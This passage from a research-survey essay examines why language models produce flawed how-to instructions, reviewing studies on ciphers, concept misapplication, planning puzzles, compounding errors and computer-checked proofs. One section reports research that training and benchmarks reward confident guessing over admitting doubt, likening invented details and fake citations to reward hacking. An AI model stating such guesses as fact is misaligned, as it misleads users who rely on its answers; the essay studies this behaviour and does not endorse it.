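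| Task for GPT-4 | Familiar case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely one |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% with the usual rules | 23% with a rare variant |

Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are more than 100 times as common in internet text as ciphers that shift each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same message with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That answer has the right number of words and the right fourth word, and it reads like something a person might have written, so only someone who decoded the message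 would know it was wrong.

The same pattern appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Cooks need both kinds of calculation, since they convert oven temperatures and multiply by 7/5 to adapt a recipe for five people to serve seven.

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the way developers train the models. They compare a chatbot's errors to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a system trained to predict text will tend to produce probable text even when its task is different. They left the effects of post-training for later work.

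The figures don't fully support either side of the argument about meaning. If GPT-4 simply applied the cipher's rule, its accuracy would not have fallen from 51% to 13% on unlikely sentences. But even 13% is more than we would expect from a model with no grasp of the rule, which would hardly ever get such sentences right. The results look more like what Beckmann and Queloz describe, a general rule competing with a habit that often overrides it.

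Training for reasoning weakened this tendency. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On most rare variants of tasks, o1 did about as well as on the common ones. For instance, it was right 99.9% of the time when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% when using the first letter. Differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order.

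On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why likelihood still matters. The written reasoning is also generated text, so it may favour likely wording, and when the model compares several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that ends in a likely answer.

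OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but the Chinese company DeepSeek let users read the reasoning of its R1 model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a cipher correctly, even though its reasoning repeatedly questioned the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". This shows a model overcoming the pull of familiar text. The doubt was reasonable, since a human codebreaker also takes nonsense as a sign of a mistake. Similar doubt would usually help with a recipe, but it would do harm when the cook's request was unusual on purpose, as with the swapped salt and sugar. When R1 had to encode a text instead, its intermediate steps were right but its final answer was wrong.

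McCoy and colleagues thought that adding a component that doesn't work by probabilities, such as one that runs Python code, might help. A chatbot with such a tool can use a program to decode a cipher or scale a recipe, though someone still has to make sure that it does. The program will be just as accurate when the answer is an unlikely one.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Beginner's guides to crochet define "inc", so a model could learn to repeat this familiar definition without being able to count the stitches in a new pattern. Teachers usually take a good definition as a sign that a person understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* whether it is safe to infer the same about models.

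Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding a concept as being able to mark every possible example of it correctly as right or wrong. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small "keystone" set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would answer correctly. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

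In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

The full test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often each model failed to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

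| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for the first task because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate. A model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so after doubling, 1 means no better than guessing.

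*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, makes several objections to the method. It accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them, and halves the rates for all three tasks, although the researchers had doubled only the first. Its other objections are better. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so the assumption that a correct definition proves human understanding is doubtful. The researchers also gave no human scores for comparison. For the psychology questions, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, but even experts may disagree about whether an anonymous post shows a particular bias.

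The study shows that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could apply the concept. This matters to anyone who tests a chatbot by asking it to explain a technique before asking for a pattern. The study has no human scores, so it can't rule out that people would make the same mistakes.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time. Despite this consistency, R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company.

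*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when a familiar definition has lost an essential part. Researchers altered definitions of technical terms and asked models whether the definitions were correct. One original definition said that in a "conversational" system, the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. The altered version left out the user and the system, so it could also describe two computers exchanging messages. No model caught the problem in 69 of the altered definitions, and 62 of those had a structural change like this one.

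Reasoning sometimes made models worse at spotting false definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. While judging a definition about computer memory, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing condition in its own words, then approved the definition as though the condition had been there. Human readers do this too, and the researchers concede that people would find some of the gaps hard to spot. But a checker that fills in gaps can miss the omissions it is supposed to catch. A chatbot that knows property law, for example, could read the sale procedure without the 30-day wait, fill in the wait from memory, and approve the procedure as complete.

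*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) describes an older and much less demanding test, in which seven models and 400 people gave 26,680 answers to short questions. In a typical item, the reader learned that John had deceived Mary and that "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and had to say whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The answer is yes, but a reader who went by word order alone could get it backwards, because Lucy's name comes before Mary's in the second statement. As a group, the models did no better than guessing and often changed their answers when asked again, while people were mostly right and rarely changed theirs.

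Dentella and colleagues concluded that current models fall short of human understanding of language. Even then, the chatbots' average score did not reflect the performance of the best model, ChatGPT-4, which got 83% right. The researchers addressed this by comparing ChatGPT-4 with the 51 people who had perfect scores, but those people were the top eighth of the human group. The study shows what seven chatbots could do at the time. It can't support a general claim that language models guess at simple sentences, especially now that much later models can follow the composed rules of an invented language.

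### Planning puzzles with the names changed

Planning puzzles are closer to written instructions, because the answer is a list of steps that must work in order. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program can check every step, so the grading doesn't depend on how well the answer reads.

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of such puzzles for language models, includes versions that replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. The prompt still states what each action requires and changes, so renaming does not affect a conventional planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It does affect a solver that relies on descriptions in its training text of people picking things up before stacking them.

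Early models failed almost completely. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 found the shortest plan for none of 600 puzzles with misleading names, and a version with post-training found it for eight. The researchers inferred that the models might be relying on the names' ordinary meanings instead of reasoning about the abstract structure. This criticism differs from Bender and Koller's, because a model that does worse when "stack" no longer means stack was getting something useful from the word.

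The best ordinary model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6% of the plain Blocksworld puzzles, but ordinary models still solved barely a few per cent of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1 was the first to do much better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), an early version solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. A conventional planner solved all 600 puzzles with misleading names, in about a quarter of a second each.

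These puzzles had at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks, and they have since added results for models from 2026. They created 360 new puzzles of eight types, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and transport problems. The models had no tools and received the rules, two worked examples from other types of puzzle and a list of common mistakes. A program checked their plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes for each puzzle. The table shows how many of the 360 puzzles each model and planner solved.

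| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more puzzles than any of the planners, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. With random strings as names, it solved only 14 fewer and finished just behind the best planner. Small differences mean little here, since Gemini solved more transport problems after the renaming (34) than before (30). But GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer puzzles after the renaming, and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer.

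Gemini's written reasoning shows that, even after renaming, it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. It could then draw on whatever it had read about them. It never recognised the other four. Renaming lowered its score by seven puzzles in each group, from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition were the main reason for its success, the drop should have been much larger on the types it didn't recognise.

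The remaining losses are also not clear evidence that the models lack understanding. A plan made of random strings is very unlikely text, so McCoy and colleagues' findings give reason to expect more mistakes in it even if the model had worked out the puzzle correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning for the renamed puzzles, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The models also used much more computing power than the conventional planners, which often needed only seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips just to run.

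The strongest language models can now plan in puzzles of this kind, contrary to what several studies concluded between 2022 and 2024, and they keep some of that ability when the names are changed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* made a narrower claim, that retrieving something similar from memory is not enough for planning in general, and this may well be right. The models that overturned the old results had training in reasoning. GPT-4.1, which did not, solved 20 of the 360 puzzles with ordinary names and none with random ones. Ordinary names still help, because every model that solved any puzzles solved fewer after the renaming.

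These puzzles are easier than household instructions in one important respect, because the prompt states every rule. A planner doesn't have to know that pizza sauce must be edible or that fat keeps egg whites from stiffening. Corrêa and colleagues therefore show that a model can work out a long sequence of valid steps from rules it has been given, even when the wording offers no help. They don't show whether it will supply the rules that a cook leaves out.

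Smaller models still have a more specific weakness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. They compared statistical models of the results and found that two separate abilities explained the scores better than one. One is judging single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is reasoning about the whole range of possible plans, for example to judge whether a situation can ever arise, or to identify what planning researchers call landmarks, the conditions every successful plan must meet at some point.

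Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judgement of single steps but did little for the other ability. Prompts that explicitly asked models to reason about landmarks helped most of the Qwen models and hurt all three Gemma 4 models. Like StepBench's gap between writing steps and ordering them, this suggests that a single "planning" score can hide very different strengths, although the comparison covers only three families of small models. When models had to say whether a proposed answer was valid, they were right 50% of the time, while a probe reading their internal activity was right 66% of the time. Some of the information they needed was therefore present internally but did not reach the output.

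The 30-day wait is a landmark in the sale of the jointly owned apartment because no lawful sale can skip it. Every step in Gemini 2.5 Pro's version was possible at the point where it appeared, so all of them would have passed if checked one at a time.

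## What causes the errors

If a chatbot writes a crochet round that needs 18 stitches when only 12 exist, it may not know what an increase does. Or it may know this but have picked a wrong digit by chance, as people who understand crochet sometimes do. Lack of understanding is one of several possible explanations, which predict mistakes in different places and call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Where mistakes should appear | What should help |
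|---|---|---|
| The model does not understand | Where familiar wording doesn't fit the facts, even in short instructions | Training that supplies what the model lacks |
| Small slips add up | Mostly in long instructions, and in different places on each attempt | Written working, calculators, a check after each step |
| Information is missing | In instructions that would have worked for someone else | Fuller requests, or questions from the chatbot |
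| Training rewards guessing | In details the model is unsure of but states confidently | Scoring that makes a wrong answer cost more than "I don't know" |
| Nobody tries the instructions out | In first drafts, with fewer after each trial | Reports of what happened when someone followed them |

More than one cause can also contribute to the same error. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have left the 30-day wait out of the property sale by a slip, because it recalled the law imperfectly, or because it did not understand what the wait was for. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to remove one possible cause and check whether the mistakes remain.

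### Slips that add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake in one step has no effect on the others. The chance that n steps contain no mistake is then

P(no mistake) = pⁿ

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.99, about 90% of ten-step sets of instructions will be free of mistakes, but only about 61% of 50-step sets will be. A model could therefore understand every step well and still make a mistake in about two out of five of the longer sets.

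Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how many steps, H, a model can complete before its chance of success falls to s:

H ≈ ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps correctly. A model that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, which is ten times as long, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

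The formula is only an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. In real instructions, some steps are harder than others, and one mistake can lead to more. Suppose 1% of the steps in a collection of 50-step patterns are wrong, an average of one mistake for every two patterns. If the mistakes are independent, about 61% of the patterns have no mistakes. If they come in groups of five, because a wrong count in one round makes the next four wrong too, at least 90% have none. The number of patterns that fail therefore depends on how the mistakes are grouped as well as on the error rate per step.

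Chang and colleagues found that GPT 5's score fell from 75% to 57% when the number of steps rose from five to ten, which is close to the 56% the formula predicts. But missing facts would produce the same decline, because each extra step may require a fact the model doesn't have.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Researchers can distinguish slips from missing knowledge by giving a model everything it needs to know. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

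Five of the seven models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given an 86% chance, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

The errors may have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes already in it. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. They counted an answer as right if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect when the history had no mistakes, but they became less accurate as the share of planted mistakes grew. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

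Self-conditioning gives some support to the description of chatbots as autocomplete. A page of wrong sums is more likely than a page of right ones to continue with another wrong sum, so a system that predicts text would tend to keep making mistakes. This differs from failing to understand addition, because the same models added correctly when the earlier sums were right.

Writing out their working removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at the hundredth turn when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because they were trained with rewards to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The program also deletes their working from earlier turns, which may help them solve each turn independently. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not write out their working, while telling those models to check their answers helped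 only partly.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one answer while staying right at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their steps, even very large models could do no more than six. When the models wrote out their steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps.

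However, not all the slips seem to have been random. If they were, running a model several times and taking the most common answer should help, because wrong totals would differ while right ones agreed. In a preliminary test, Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from this. Perhaps the same mistakes recurred across attempts, or right answers were too rare to stand out.

Adding a list of numbers is also unusually forgiving, because the order doesn't matter. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights, on procedures in which the order does matter. Each procedure had 5 to 95 steps, and each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier results. The models' average accuracy on the final answer fell from 63% for the shortest procedures to 20% for the longest. For the ten models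 that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%.

A constant error rate per step would produce nearly the same fall in these figures, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that models become less reliable as procedures get longer. A model with a 96% chance of getting each step right would complete an average of 89% of a five-step procedure before its first mistake, and about 25% of a 95-step one. It would finish only 2% of the longest procedures without a mistake, far below the 20% of final answers that were right. Much of that difference probably comes from averaging across models and tasks, since a strong model doing additions succeeds far more often than a weak one doing divisions. Some models also reached the right answer despite a wrong step.

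The kinds of mistakes did change. Arithmetic slips remained the most common first error, but using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step rose from 22.5% of first errors to 36.3%. Accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps back. The partial-understanding view also predicts such mistakes, which are failures of state tracking. For 43% of the wrong answers on the longest procedures, the scoring program found no readable answer, which is little evidence for or against either explanation. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

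Slips explain much less of what goes wrong in household instructions. To explain GPT 5's score of 68% on How2Everything, independent slips would have to spoil between 2.5% and 7.4% of its steps, depending on the length of the procedure, which is hundreds of times the rate in the sums. The comparison is rough, because the judge made mistakes and the two tests may not have run the model in the same way. Still, a gap that large suggests that a step in a recipe is much harder for the model than an addition, perhaps because the model lacks a fact it needs or doesn't use it.

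### What writers and readers leave out

People who write instructions leave out what they expect their readers to know. A cake recipe says to grease the tin and pour in the batter, but rarely says that the tin should be empty. A model trained on thousands of such recipes learns to leave out the same details, even though the person asking may be a beginner who needs them.

People who ask for instructions leave out their own circumstances, often because they don't know which ones matter. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, Rettberg (2024) describes searching Google in Norwegian for how to install a dryer at home in Bergen. Most results were for gas dryers, which aren't used in Norway, and even those for electric dryers were written for set-ups that don't exist there. Rettberg concluded that the results were machine translations of pages from elsewhere. The advice was presumably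 sound for the homes it was written for. A chatbot trained mostly on instructions from other countries could easily give similarly unsuitable advice.

If missing information causes the errors, the same model should succeed once it has the missing fact, and a human expert given only the original request should fail too. This explanation doesn't fit Woolner's narwhal pattern, which got worse when she made her request more detailed. It may better fit the errors in phone repair instructions, because the models that Rahman and colleagues tested could not ask whether a battery was swollen.

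Missing information only partly explains the bromide case, because the doctors who reported it thought a medical professional would have asked about the purpose. An expert can often tell when important information is missing. Telling chatbots to ask more questions is only a partial remedy, because someone who wants to boil an egg doesn't want to answer ten questions first. The chatbot has to identify which unstated fact would change the advice, and that takes some of the understanding that the missing-information explanation was supposed to leave out.

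### Rewards for a confident guess

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question does better to guess than to leave it blank, as long as wrong answers lose no marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers put language models in the same position. ("Hallucinate" usually means to state plausible falsehoods.) Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to give the date only if it was known, and it gave three different wrong dates.

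Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Some facts follow no rule. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can get it right only if the training text contains it often enough to learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rate of false answers about such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

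A more general result compares writing answers with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the answers are valid and half are errors, and the model "accepts" an answer if it gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − two corrections

One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as there are for birthdays. The other is small when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies reasonably well, which next-token training encourages. When both are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the answers in the quiz should write errors at least about 20% of the time.

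The errors come from fitting a model to the whole distribution of plausible text when the evidence can't separate true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues stress that the errors don't depend on writing one word at a time, since human speakers do that too. Understanding what a birthday is doesn't help someone guess a stranger's, so getting an arbitrary fact wrong is poor evidence that a model lacks understanding.

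Post-training could teach the model to admit doubt, but the benchmarks that developers compete on discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth graded answers on a scale, but under its instructions an admission of doubt might have scored lower than a fair answer with an invented fact in it. Right-or-wrong marking also gives no credit for requests for clarification, so it may discourage the model from asking about circumstances the user left out.

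Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering pays only when the model is more than t confident. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before they answer, uses a charge of four points, which puts the threshold at 80%. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a dish needs four hours in a slow cooker. Under ordinary marking, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and admitting doubt earns none. With the charge, guessing loses a point on average:

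0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1

A stated confidence threshold would let one model be strict about wiring a socket and relaxed about a garnish. Earlier training methods fixed a single penalty, so developers generally had to retrain a model to change how cautious it was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that lets the user set the threshold, largely without harming the model's general abilities. This supports the claim that rewards can change how readily a model guesses.

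It doesn't show how many errors the rewards caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate the two by experiment.

The guessing account works best for confident but wrong details in instructions, such as the length of a legal notice period, which is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday. Anyone who can multiply can work out the number of stitches in the third round of a circle, so the remedy for that kind of error is calculation. The account explains omissions less well, because a student who bluffs writes something down, whereas the glazed-nut recipe in How2Everything gave no cooking time. Penalizing mistakes might even produce more omissions, because leaving out a doubtful detail is one way to avoid being wrong.

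How2Everything also rewards guessing, because its judge counts a refusal as a failure. Even ideal scoring would only get a model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving a false cooking time. That is much safer, but the cook would still have to look up the correct time elsewhere.

### Advice that nobody tries out

A chatbot usually gets no feedback on whether its advice worked. Language models have done far better on tasks where a program can test each attempt than one would expect from their record with household instructions.

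The most extreme example comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a checker that accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If Claude had a 99% chance of getting each intermediate theorem right and nothing caught its mistakes, the chance of a flawless proof would have been less than one in 10¹²⁸. With Lean checking, a faulty attempt only delays the proof, because Claude tries again.

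Checking alone was not enough. *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, reports that many copies of Claude worked in parallel and lost track of the project's state as it grew. The researchers then moved the work to a platform that kept a map of which theorems were proved and which ones each unproved theorem still needed. Like the stitch total at the end of a crochet round, the map kept a record so that the worker did not have to rely on memory.

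Claude also had a plan to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on a computer-checked proof of the same theorem, explains in Xena's blog post *FLT* (2026) that Claude's proof follows a 1995 exposition of the original argument. Claude's job was mostly to carry out that plan in far greater detail than any person had written down.

A checker also can't detect whether it was given the right statement to check. Lean confirms that the steps prove the statement at the top of the file. Anthropic therefore compared that statement with the one in Lean's standard library, to make sure Claude had proved Fermat's theorem and not something similar. The equivalent for a recipe would be to write down the whole goal, including that the result should be fit to eat.

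Results on physical tasks are more mixed. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well language models could write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

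Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts to load the dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with a sock or shirt in the washing machine. Five practice runs should have produced more than that if a lack of trials were the only thing holding the models back. The overall score also can't show how much practice contributed to the successes.

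The robot test is only indirect evidence about written advice. A person following instructions for loading a washing machine does the physical work, so a model that can't pick up a wet towel may still explain the job well. By contrast, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the results after five iterations "astonishingly good". This is a single demonstration by the model's maker, but it shows improvement over repeated attempts, which someone who asks only once for a narwhal doesn't get.

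Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But the split is still informative, because a weak research idea doesn't produce an error message the way failing code does.

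How-to instructions don't belong clearly on either side of this gap. Checking whether a cake has risen is as easy as checking many pieces of code, but nobody bakes the cake and feeds the result back to the model, during training or afterwards. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap, crochet patterns in a strict notation, which a simulator can test, should improve sooner than recipes.

### Drafts by people and drafts by machines

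Someone who holds the form-only view could reply that people use a checker when they can't trust the writer, and that a writer who knew what the words meant would need less checking. On this view, Lean supplies the contact with the subject that Claude lacks, and Claude's success with Lean shows how much a system can do without understanding if something else catches its mistakes.

The reply overstates the checker's role. Lean can reject a line and report what is wrong with it, but it doesn't write the next one. If a proof had only ten plausible lines at each of 20 points, trying every combination would take 10²⁰ attempts, so whatever chose the lines must have chosen very well. A defender of the form-only view could accept this and fairly add that a Lean proof consists entirely of form. The Fermat proof strongly supports the claim that models can reason through long chains of steps, but it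 is weak evidence that they understand yarn or egg whites.

People who plainly understand their subject also rely on checks, which counts more directly against the reply. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 that contained an error, as Bailey (2026) recalls in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, and he needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to repair it. Knitting and crochet designers often ask volunteers to make an item from the draft pattern before they publish it, and some also pay a technical editor to check the sizes and stitch counts. Cookbook publishers have testers cook the recipes.

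A chatbot can now do much of the technical editor's work. But unless a user reports back, it has no equivalent of the volunteers, who would have noticed within the hour that ChatGPT's ball came out flat.

A fair comparison would also require the failure rate of instructions written by people. The two large tests of generated procedures can't measure that rate, because they use a published procedure as the standard. They would count a human-written recipe with a serious omission as correct, and might mark a model down for including the missing step. A score of 68% or 92% therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot is better or worse than an ordinary how-to website.

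The designer of a published crochet pattern usually makes the toy while writing the instructions, so the pattern records something that already exists, and testers may then make it again. A chatbot's pattern is a plan for a toy that nobody has made. Much of the difference between published patterns and a chatbot's could come from checking the published ones.

To separate the two explanations, someone could ask experienced designers to write a crochet pattern for an unfamiliar animal without crocheting any of it, then have testers make toys from the designers' patterns and a current chatbot's. If the designers' toys also came out misshapen, the lack of trials would explain most of the chatbot's failures. If they came out roughly right, the designers would have something that the chatbot lacks, though it might just be the memory of several hundred earlier toys, many of which also went wrong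 the first time.
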